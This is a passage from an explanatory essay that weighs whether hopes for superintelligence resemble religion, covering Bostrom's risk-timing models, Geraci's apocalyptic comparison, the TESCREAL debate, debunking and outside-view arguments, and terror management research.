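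Other readers objected to the 97% figure by comparing two plans. The first carries a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. The second kills 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live that long. Both give the same life expectancy. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, yet it is arguably better than the first, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

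Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching at any risk below 97% would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He also said that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, and that the lottery would produce extremely unequal outcomes. These replies are fair for the 97% figure but help less with the later models, where launching at a risk of around 20% can still come out as best. Jones warns of a similar problem in his own work, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people feel the two are different, which could justify more caution.

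That feeling makes sense if future people matter. People die waiting during a delay, but extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that, for someone who counts all possible future lives equally, cutting existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On that view, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, delaying a launch with a 20% risk by a year would be worthwhile if it removed more than 0.08 percentage points of that risk, instead of 0.6. Even so, Binder found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity,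 and that selfish actors should accept more.

Bostrom has replied that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, so his restriction is closer to real politics than the alternative. But people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any, and even modest concern changes the result. In his timing model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, people who care only about their own lifespans do best to wait 9.4 years, when the risk at launch is about 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about ten years longer and launch at a risk of about 6%.

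## How hopes for superintelligence resemble religion, and how they differ

Religions have long promised eternal life, an end to want and a being that knows everything. Some people now expect much the same from superintelligent AI, so critics often call their hopes a religion. Whether the critics are right depends largely on how they define religion.

### Two ways to define religion

Some scholars define religion by its content. In 1871, the English anthropologist Edward Tylor defined it as belief in spiritual beings. Others define it by what it does for people. The American sociologist Milton Yinger wrote in 1970 that a religion is a system of beliefs and practices that a group uses to struggle with the ultimate problems of human life, such as suffering and death.

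Under Tylor's definition, hoping for superintelligence is not religious, because a superintelligence would be a machine, not a spiritual being. Under Yinger's definition, it can be religious if people share the hope, organise their lives around it and rely on it when they think about dying. Merely expecting AI to find a cure for arthritis isn't religious under either definition.

Both definitions have awkward results. Tylor's excludes a Buddhist who meditates every day but believes in no gods or spirits, while Yinger's includes revolutionary communism, which gave its members comrades, a purpose and a future they thought worth dying for. Calling AI enthusiasm religious in Yinger's sense therefore likens it to political movements as much as to churches.

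*AI and Religion* (Prohl, 2026) uses an even broader definition. Prohl, a professor of religious studies at Heidelberg, counts as religion any cultural practice that uses objects and routines to make unverifiable assumptions seem plausible. She argues that AI already fits, because executives describe a superhuman problem-solver, museums show glowing networks in darkened rooms, and millions of people carry a phone that answers any question within seconds. Users don't call this religion, but she thinks their label doesn't determine whether it is one.

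Some of Prohl's evidence is weaker than it sounds. She cites Altman's remark about an "intelligence in the sky", but he was describing what OpenAI sells. Users can also check much of what a chatbot tells them. Someone who asks for code and sees it run has good evidence that the chatbot is competent, whereas people who pray, as she notes, have to interpret later events as an answer.

The sociologist Stef Aupers spent four months in Silicon Valley in 2001 and interviewed about 40 people who worked with advanced computing. In The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past*, he recalls a programmer who called himself Reason and said, "Everybody who wants to become a god will become a god!" A software designer expected people to bargain with AIs as their ancestors had bargained with spirits, because the machines would be too complex to understand. Aupers accepts that such beliefs fall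 outside the usual definitions of religion, since they have no long tradition, institutions or settled doctrine, but he concludes that scholars should revise the definitions. They may have good reasons to do so, but it would not be a discovery that belief in AI fits a definition widened to include it.

### Geraci's comparison with the end of the world

The most detailed comparison, Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), avoids this problem by starting from particular ancient texts. It identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. The writers felt alienated from a world in which good people suffered, longed for God to replace it with a heavenly one, and expected God to give people new, purified bodies fit to live there.

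Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds all three elements in the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil:

| Element | Ancient texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Evil rules the world and sin taints people | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| A new world | God founds a perfect kingdom, soon | Intelligent machines create a virtual world and spread through the universe, soon |
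| New bodies | The dead rise in glorified, angelic bodies | Uploaded minds live in robots, then in virtual bodies |

Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. Kurzweil writes that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Both expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that the order of events is also similar to that in Revelation, where Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God makes everything new. Moravec expects people to live comfortably among helpful robots before biological humanity ends.

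Moravec and Kurzweil also treat the outcome as certain, because of evolution and the exponential growth of computing, where the ancient texts rely on God's plan. Almost all the writers Geraci studies reject the Jewish and Christian God, but he argues that they use old themes of salvation to give their books authority. Kurzweil describes his work as a "spiritual quest" and writes that people need a new religion.

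The modern version lacks the hope for justice. The ancient writers expected God to punish the oppressors and reward the faithful. Moravec and Kurzweil see death as a technical fault, and their uploading machine would work the same way however good or bad a person had been.

Similar hopes can also arise independently. China's First Emperor, who knew nothing of Jewish prophecy, sent expeditions to find an elixir of immortality in the third century BC. Because people everywhere want to avoid death, the wish for a longer life is little evidence of where Kurzweil's ideas came from, but the combination of a sudden turning point, new bodies and a resurrection is harder to explain as coincidence. Fyodorov's ideas were certainly linked to religion, because he was a devout Orthodox Christian who regarded raising the dead as a duty God had given to humanity.

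Geraci's best evidence for religious influence is a contrast between Japan and the United States. When industrial robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In Shinto, objects as well as people can have spiritual power, and Geraci thinks this helps explain why the Japanese welcomed robots into everyday life instead of expecting machines to replace the body. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so the contrast can't show how much of their different attitudes to machines is due to religion.

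Geraci's case also rests mainly on four books by two men. Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci counts in the same movement, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Geraci shows that the ideas spread widely. One of his examples is a profile of Kurzweil in *Rolling Stone*, but the journalist who wrote it didn't believe the ideas.

### From the Fall of Adam to "TESCREAL"

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the connection between religion and technology back to the Middle Ages, when he argued some Christians began to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that religion could partly restore humanity's lost innocence, and that the arts and sciences could partly restore its lost power over nature. Noble followed this idea through to space travel, genetic engineering and AI.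 In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, the religion scholars J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen present today's AI as the latest stage of the history Noble described.

Noble's argument is most convincing where inventors stated their religious reasons, as Bacon did. An atheist engineer who wants to abolish disease shares Bacon's aim but may have a different reason, such as a sick child.

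In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined an acronym for what they see as the modern creed. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism and extropianism, the Californian version that Max More led.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that the singularity is coming and that people should help to bring it about.
- Cosmism, here mainly the computer scientist Ben Goertzel's 2010 programme of merging with machines and spreading through space.
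- Rationalism, a community that tries to reason better and grew up around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong.
- Effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle of ideologies motivates much of the effort to build AGI, and that it grew out of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They believe the eugenicists' racism and contempt for disabled people persist in these ideologies. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can test those for safety. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* sets out their evidence. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.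 Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, also gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute.

Torres, a former evangelical Christian who became a transhumanist and then turned against the movement, also calls the bundle a secular religion. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres says it promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and a heaven "in the literal heavens". Cryonics offers a kind of resurrection for those who die too soon.

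The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan accepts part of Torres's argument. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan compares the term to "liberal democracy". A medieval peasant visiting America would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech, and a newcomer to Silicon Valley may notice assumptions that its residents overlook. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to determine the future. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also thinks it natural for atheists to look for meaning in improving this world, since they don't expect a better one after death.

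Other critics are harsher. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the idea was "highly polemical" and ignored the many strands of AI's history that don't fit. James Hughes, who runs a transhumanist institute, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, made the same complaint from the left in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (cited in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*, 2025). The religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns adds in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* that eugenics was ordinary science a century ago, so a link to it is too common to discredit anyone. Modern statistics, for example, developed alongside it.

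Shared donors and organisations are good evidence that these people form a network, but much weaker evidence that they share a faith. Torres explains even the fight between people who want to halt AI and people who want to accelerate it as a family quarrel. Real religions do have such quarrels, and Brennan jokes that Lutherans most hate other kinds of Lutheran. But if both agreement and disagreement count as signs of a single religion, it's hard to imagine what would count against the theory.

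### Four cases

The comparison is more precise when it is about particular people. The table uses five features of many religions to compare an actual AI church, Kurzweil, an executive who promises cures, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

| Feature | Way of the Future | Kurzweil | Executive promising cures | Person expecting extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A saviour | A future AI "Godhead" | Technology that people merge with | A tool that scientists direct | None is coming |
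| A date | None | 2029 and 2045 | A range of years | Soon, usually with no fixed date |
| A community | Hardly any evidence of one | Readers, conferences, transhumanist groups | Employees and investors | Often a close one |
| A ritual | None at first | Daily pills, taken for their effects | None | Some meet at the winter solstice |
| A demand for faith | Worship of something not yet built | Trust in a trend | Trust in a forecast | Trust in an argument |

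Way of the Future should be the clearest example of hopes for superintelligence resembling religion. Anthony Levandowski, who had helped start Google's self-driving car project, registered it as a church in California in 2015. Its stated purpose was the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). Levandowski took the title of Dean and planned a scripture called "The Manual", according to Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017).

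But the church had almost no religious life. Valentino (2024), in *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, found that it reported no activities, income or spending to the tax authorities from 2015 to 2017, and still had no liturgy or place of worship at the start of 2017. Levandowski drafted its bylaws the day after Uber, then his employer, threatened to fire him in a dispute over files taken from Google. He dissolved the church at the end of 2020 and gave its money, about $175,000, to a civil rights fund. In 2023 he announced a revival with "a couple thousand" members, but Valentino found only an online group of 342 people with a weekly prayer and no proven connection to Levandowski.

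Levandowski's god wouldn't have met Tylor's definition either, because Levandowski seems to have used "god" as another word for superintelligence. He told *Wired* that it would not make lightning or cause hurricanes, but asked what else people could call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human.

Kurzweil has no church, but he has more of the features of a religion. He gives dates, has a large following and offers an answer to death. His pills are the least religious part. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, reports that Kurzweil takes hundreds of supplements a day to avoid dying just before the machines arrive. Taking them every day in the hope of being saved sounds like a ritual, but unlike someone taking communion, he expects physical effects, and a blood test could show that some of the pills don't work.

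The comparison with religion is much weaker for an executive who promises cures. Hassabis gives a range of years and expects scientists to do much of the work, and clinical trials will show whether a particular drug works. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei warned against seeing practical technological goals in religious terms and said he disliked hearing company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Van Geuns still sees prophecy in Amodei's claim that AI will take humanity where it "was already headed", only faster. The claim does resemble a belief in destiny, although Amodei also thinks people will have to fight for democracy and may lose.

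People who expect AI to kill everyone are in one respect the least like religious believers in an apocalypse, although they seem the most apocalyptic. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, points out that a religious apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, because good finally triumphs. Human extinction would end that order, leaving nobody to care about right and wrong. Yudkowsky tells his readers to support laws that would prevent the disaster, and doesn't tell them that the righteous will survive it.

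Yudkowsky does have a lost paradise, since he believes that a superintelligence with the right goals could abolish death. His followers also once had something like a hell. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but didn't help create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea because, he said, it had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Epstein considers the belief in this "basilisk" larger and more influential than Way of the Future. The idea clearly resembles hell, but frightening some readers is very different from founding a religion, and few people seem to have changed their lives because of it.

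This group has the strongest community of the four. Its members share houses, parties and a vocabulary, and since 2011 some have met around the winter solstice for songs and speeches about darkness and hope. They have something like a congregation, while Levandowski, who claimed to have a religion, could show almost none. Yet they say they have no religion, and they reject the comparison more firmly than most. Drexel, of the Hudson Institute think tank, writes that they "object strenuously" to the suggestion that they hold an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the present world and what follows it.

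### What a machine god would lack

A superintelligence would depend on the physical world for chips and electricity, and it couldn't send a signal faster than light. In Christianity and Islam, God created the laws of physics and can suspend them. Most believers see this as a difference in kind, however intelligent the machine is.

The boundary is less clear for Mormons, because Joseph Smith taught that God was once a man. Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity were "the same thing" in his mind. Cannon's hope for technology is religious under either definition because he is a Mormon, so the similarity doesn't make Kurzweil's hope supernatural.

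Superintelligence also differs from the New Jerusalem of Revelation because people have to build it, and they may build it badly. Bostrom calculates how many years to postpone AI so that it goes better, a calculation that would make no sense for the Last Judgement. Moravec and Kurzweil are closest to the ancient texts here because they treat progress as inevitable. Some Christians, however, have believed that paradise depends on human effort. Many American Protestants of the nineteenth century thought that they had to reform society before Christ would return, and they campaigned against slavery and alcohol partly for that reason.

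Finally, many claims about AI can be publicly shown to be false. Globaia notes that Yudkowsky once predicted the singularity for 2025, and that year has passed. Religious predictions can fail in public too. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, many left, but others decided that the date referred to an event in heaven, where nobody could check it. Believers in the singularity could protect their forecasts in a similar way, because there is no agreed threshold for it.

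Some of these hopes are easier to test than others. A trial can show whether a drug works, and economists can measure whether food has become cheaper. But no experiment could show that an upload is the same person as the original, so anyone who relies on uploading to survive comes closer to religious faith than someone waiting for a cancer drug.

### How believers and insiders see it

Whether or not these hopes form a religion, the Catholic Church treats part of them as a rival. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on the Church's teaching) about AI. He expressed concern about transhumanism's vision of a "salvation" made possible by technology (Deseret News, 2026), and compared the attempt to build an AI future without God to the Tower of Babel (The Dialog, *Pope Leo’s AI encyclical — Magnifica Humanitas — warns of dehumanization*, 2026).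 The encyclical asks people to accept human limitations as "a natural and positive reality" (Leo XIV, 2026). Bostrom wrote his fable of the dragon against that attitude to ageing. He and Leo disagree about whether people should try to defeat death with technology.

Despite some hostility, religious leaders and AI companies do talk to each other. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical, and the Vatican has held talks with technology companies for nearly a decade, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). Anthropic also invited about 15 Christian leaders to a two-day meeting, where they discussed how its AI, Claude, should answer grieving users and whether Claude could be a "child of God", according to a *Washington Post* report quoted by Slashdot. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University,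 told Scientific American that the company had realised its power was "outstripping their in-house wisdom". DZ Kalman, who attended a gathering on AI and religion that Anthropic hosted, hopes that Silicon Valley will stop seeing religious wisdom as niche and divisive, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026). Asking religious leaders for advice does not make a company a religious organisation.

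Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that he sometimes thought much of the enthusiasm for AGI was "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture", as quoted in Christianity Today. On this account, people have an unmet religious need and turn to AGI to fill it.

Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff, writes in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026) that "building God" is a running joke at Bay Area parties and that nobody she has met means it literally. She doesn't think her colleagues took up AI to replace a lost faith. In her view, the work raises old questions for them about what people are and what happens after death, and it has made her own search for answers more urgent. She now attends churches and synagogues and prays, though she remains agnostic. If AGI had filled a religious need for her, she would have less reason to look for God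 elsewhere. But hers is one case, and some of her colleagues could still have come to AI to replace a lost faith.

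## Does the resemblance to religion count against the hopes?

Critics who compare hopes for AI with religion usually mean it as an objection. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* recalls that one critic summed up Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as "the Rapture of the Nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Christ will lift the faithful up to heaven. In Boing Boing's *AI alarmism* (2016), the novelist Cory Doctorow describes the singularity as a spiritual belief that can pass for a scientific prediction.

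Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. The hope that superintelligence will end want and death closely resembles religious hope.
2. People hold hopes of that kind because they wish them to be true, not because they have evidence.
3. So the hope is probably unfounded.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it tries to discredit a belief by explaining why people hold it. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot uses one against warnings about AI, arguing that the warnings' similarity to old prophecies makes them less important for policy and more interesting as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties".

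Geraci's comparison supports the first premise, at least for Moravec and Kurzweil. The second needs separate evidence, because people can hold similar hopes for different reasons. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) points out that medicine can heal the sick, even though religion also promises to.

The second premise also assumes that religious hopes lack evidence, which believers deny. In May 2011, a radio preacher's followers expected the Rapture on a particular Saturday. The First Things article *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* argued that transhumanists who laughed at them were open to the same ridicule.

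### Where a belief comes from

Rejecting a belief as false because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Dreams are a poor source of knowledge about chemistry, but experiments have since shown that the benzene molecule is a ring.

The origin of a belief does matter when there is no other evidence for it. A stopped clock that shows three is no reason to think it is three o'clock, although it may be. In the same way, a successful debunking argument removes a reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If wishful thinking explains why so many people expect AI to defeat death, the number of people who expect it is not evidence that it will happen. Other evidence, such as the results of anti-ageing drug trials, is unaffected.

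In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) suggests looking at how believers gather evidence and whether they act on what they say. In a May 2012 poll, 8% of people worldwide said the world would end that December, but few of them seem to have taken out large loans, which they would never have had to repay if they were right. Climate scientists who predict catastrophe, by contrast, gather evidence under hostile scrutiny, and some decide not to have children. Levy suspects that some people enjoy predictions of AI doom as stories, but he thinks it is too soon to judge the experts who make them.

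His test works less well for hopes about AI, because people can often make money by acting on them. An engineer who leaves a university for an AI company may expect a new world or may want the salary. Sincere beliefs can also be wrong, as when William Miller's most committed followers expected Christ to return in 1844.

The science journalist John Horgan had called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from war and climate change. In an interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. Yudkowsky replied, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people."

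Yudkowsky's example was an AI that improves itself, where each improvement lets it find another one *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, all the improvements together never reach twice the size of the first. If *k* is 1.1, fifty rounds add up to more than 1,100 times the first, and the process is still speeding up. The value of *k* depends on facts about algorithms and computers, not on whether engineers fear death. Some people will be escapist whatever *k* is, so their existence is almost no evidence about its value. He compared this to a belief in goblins in a closet, which can be tested by opening the door but not by calling the belief childish.

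He also rejected the label's implication of promised rescue, saying that a good outcome will take hard work and that it is false to tell people wonderful times will come by default.

This answers Horgan, but most people can't estimate *k*, so they have to decide whom to trust. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski imagines visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their arguments seem unanswerable, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and Cegłowski thinks that is reason enough to doubt them. MIRI replied that it is as easy to mock a clown who says 2 + 2 = 4 as one who says 2 + 2 = 5. Both have a point, because people who can check an argument should ignore how its proponents look and behave, but people who can't check it have little else to go by.

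### A hundred failed prophecies

A better argument is based only on results, not motives. Psychologists distinguish the inside view, predicting from the details of a case, from the outside view, predicting from the record of similar cases. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When researchers asked when they had usually finished such work, they said one day before, so the outside view would have given them the right answer.

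In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky recounts how a LessWrong user called taw applied this to the singularity. Taw put it in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", said that this class had a success rate of 0%, and concluded that people should dismiss the singularity.

A record of 0% doesn't justify a probability of zero, though. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened *s* times in *n* attempts, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 100 predictions that all failed, that is 1/102, or about 1%.

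Evidence about the new case can then change the figure. A chance of 1/102 equals odds of 1 to 101. Evidence that is 50 times more likely if the prediction is true than if it is false would raise those odds to 50 to 101, a probability of about 33%. The record therefore justifies starting with strong doubt but not ignoring the evidence.

The rule also treats the 100 failures as independent, but many prophets copied one another or read the same verses of Revelation. If the 100 failures amount to only ten independent attempts, the starting chance is 1/12, or about 8%, and the same evidence raises it to 82%.

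The choice of reference class can matter even more. In *Outside View of Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) compared the singularity with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which was followed by much faster growth. Human hunters doubled in number every 230,000 years and farmers every 860, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. Hanson extrapolated that after another such change the economy would double every week or two.

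Farming and industry both began within roughly the last 10,000 years, which gives a randomly chosen century about a 2% chance of containing such a change. This count ignores the shrinking gaps between changes. Someone else might class AGI with technologies that large companies are already building, and guess that one in five of those succeeds. The table shows how evidence of different strengths, all invented for illustration, would change each starting estimate.

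| Class chosen | Chance before the evidence | Evidence 5 times likelier if true | 50 times | 500 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of a new world | 1% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| Changes like farming and industry | 2% | 9% | 51% | 91% |
| Technologies companies are building | 20% | 56% | 93% | 99% |

Yudkowsky calls this contest "reference class tennis". If he had to choose a reference class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which the world did not go on as before. He prefers to ask what makes an outside view work. It worked for the students' essays because the same people did the same kind of task each time. A preacher interpreting Revelation and an engineer measuring a computer program have much less in common.

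But engineers also have a poor record of prediction. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His prediction is plausibly a closer comparison for today's forecasts than any religious prophecy is. The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who listed domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars among the futures that never arrived. Pinker argued that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely.

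Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that he had never wanted to end the discussion. He proposed examining how reliable ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had been in other people's forecasts. That would help more than arguing over the reference class, because it would test the concepts the inside view depends on.

### Is belief in AGI like a conspiracy theory?

Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, argues in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025) that a record of failures will not persuade believers in AGI, because they treat every failure as a delay. He accepts that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy theory and that some of the field's results are jaw-dropping. But he sees in both AGI and conspiracy theories a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a truth that only insiders see, and a hope of salvation.

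In an MIT Technology Review essay, Heaven argues that the idea of AGI is impossible to debunk because it keeps changing. Shane Legg, who suggested the term, told him that he hadn't had an especially clear definition in mind. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, they postponed their dates for AGI and went on believing. Heaven also interviewed Jeremy Cohen, a scholar who had studied an Arizona group whose members thought they were immortal. When one member died, the others decided that the person must have done something wrong.

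Some of this difficulty comes from the form of the prediction. "Someone will build AGI one day" can come true, but no number of years without AGI can refute it. The same is true of "someone will cure Alzheimer's one day", which nobody calls a conspiracy theory. A definition and a date make either claim testable. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years will have failed if no system has the full range of human cognitive abilities by the end of 2029. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, the test in a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI was whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. That test is strange, but a system could still fail it.

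Postponing a date isn't always an evasion either, since people should expect AGI later after a disappointing model and sooner after an impressive one. Hassabis brought his date forward in 2026, whereas even a member's death could not make the Arizona group less sure.

The events of 2026 count against part of Heaven's case. He called a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", and quoted the philosopher Shannon Vallor saying there was no real evidence AGI was coming. In late 2025 another sceptic, the computer scientist Cal Newport, argued in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that AI coding tools barely got past basic demonstrations. About a year later AI had written the Riemann proof in code. Anyone with a suitable computer can check that result, though it doesn't amount to AGI.

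David Krueger, an AI researcher who expects AGI within about five years, told Heaven that the real article of faith was that AGI won't happen. His reply is stronger now than when he gave it, but Heaven's complaint about definitions still holds.

### The same argument against doom

If these arguments discredit hopes for AI, they discredit fears about it too. Taw's class explicitly included evil new worlds as well as good ones. Human Progress compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain in Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers no theory that data could refute. To be consistent, an enthusiast who dismisses Yudkowsky for sounding like a prophet should apply the same standard to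 promises of universal abundance.

Yudkowsky's own record of prediction is poor. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger "and still be right". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds a common pattern in how fears of technological apocalypse spread, but it too treats the plausibility of each fear as a separate question.

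Past failures may count for less against predictions of extinction than against predictions of paradise. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out that nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction that everyone would die. Survivors would see a record of failed predictions even if the danger had been high. A paradise would have left plenty of witnesses. The argument doesn't apply to predictions like Ehrlich's, since billions of people would have survived his famines and remembered them. It also gives no reason to expect extinction.

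### Capability is only part of the hope

The Riemann proof is much more likely if AI can outthink the best humans than if it can't, so it should greatly raise confidence that AI can become very capable. But the proof is about equally likely whether the owners of AI share their wealth or keep it, and whether or not medicine can stop ageing, so it should barely change confidence about either question.

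This is easy to overlook because the hopes usually come as a single story, and added details can make a story more convincing even though they make it less probable. Yudkowsky told Horgan about an experiment at a 1982 forecasting congress. One group of experts estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union would break down completely. Another group estimated the chance of the breakdown alone. The first group's estimate was higher, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

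Suppose someone thinks AI has a 50% chance of becoming capable enough to transform the world. If it does, they think there is a 70% chance that people will keep control of it. If people keep control, they put the chance that the gains will be widely shared at 50%, and if the gains are shared, the chance that medicine will defeat ageing in time for people now alive at 50%. The chance of all four happening is the product of these figures, or about 9%. If the progress of 2026 raised the first figure to 90%, the chance of all four would rise only to about 16%. A successful trial of a drug that slows ageing would raise the last figure, while a proof of another famous theorem would barely change it.

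## Psychological explanations: fear of death, control and meaning

Debunking arguments against hopes for AI depend on the claim that people hold these hopes because they meet psychological needs. Psychologists have studied three needs that could lead to such hopes: protection from the fear of death, a sense that the world is under control, and a feeling that one's life matters. Most of their experiments concern religion, medicine or science in general rather than AI, and several well-known results were not reproduced when other researchers repeated the experiments.

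### Terror management theory

In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that people build much of their culture to avoid facing their own mortality. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned his idea into terror management theory in the 1980s. According to the theory, people pursue two kinds of immortality to cope with knowing that they will die (Jong, 2020, *Death anxiety and religion*). Literal immortality means continuing to live, whether through medicine, an elixir or an afterlife. Symbolic immortality means leaving behind something that lasts, such as children or a contribution to one's country.

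Religion offers both literal and symbolic immortality, and AGI could too. An engineer who helps to build it may hope for a cure for ageing as well as a place in history.

The theory makes two testable predictions. Reminding people of death should make them hold more firmly to beliefs that offer immortality, and the reminder should have less effect if they have just received some assurance of immortality.

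Psychologists call such a reminder mortality salience. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, describe the usual procedure. Some participants write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them as they die. Others write about dental pain or watching television. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, everyone judges something that challenges their values, such as an essay by an immigrant who criticises the United States. If American participants who wrote about death dislike the author more than the others do, the researchers conclude that these participants are defending their worldview.

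### Life extension in place of an afterlife

If terror management theory is right, hope for a technology that ends death could ease an atheist's fear of dying the way belief in heaven eases a Christian's. Lifshin and colleagues (2018) tested part of this idea in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension*. They reminded some participants of death, and gave some an essay arguing that medicine could plausibly extend life indefinitely. Among people who were not very religious, the reminder and the essay each lowered belief in an afterlife and raised support for life extension. The reminder had no such effect on highly religious people.

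The researchers also found that the fall in afterlife belief statistically accounted for the rise in support for life extension, as if people were exchanging one hope for the other. This kind of analysis can't establish that the first change caused the second. A simple reading of the theory also wouldn't predict that a reminder of death would weaken anyone's belief in an afterlife. Defenders can reply that people look for immortality where their worldview allows it, so a secular person turns to medicine rather than heaven. That may be true, but a theory is harder to refute if it allows reminders of death to either strengthen or weaken belief in an afterlife.

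Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020) made a more direct comparison in *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects*. In their first experiment, they affirmed or denied an afterlife to 382 atheists, then reminded some of them of death. The reminder made the atheists defend their secular worldview more strongly, even when an afterlife had been affirmed. In the second experiment, 360 atheists read about either an afterlife or indefinite life extension through medicine. The reminder again increased defensiveness in the afterlife group, but not in the life-extension group.

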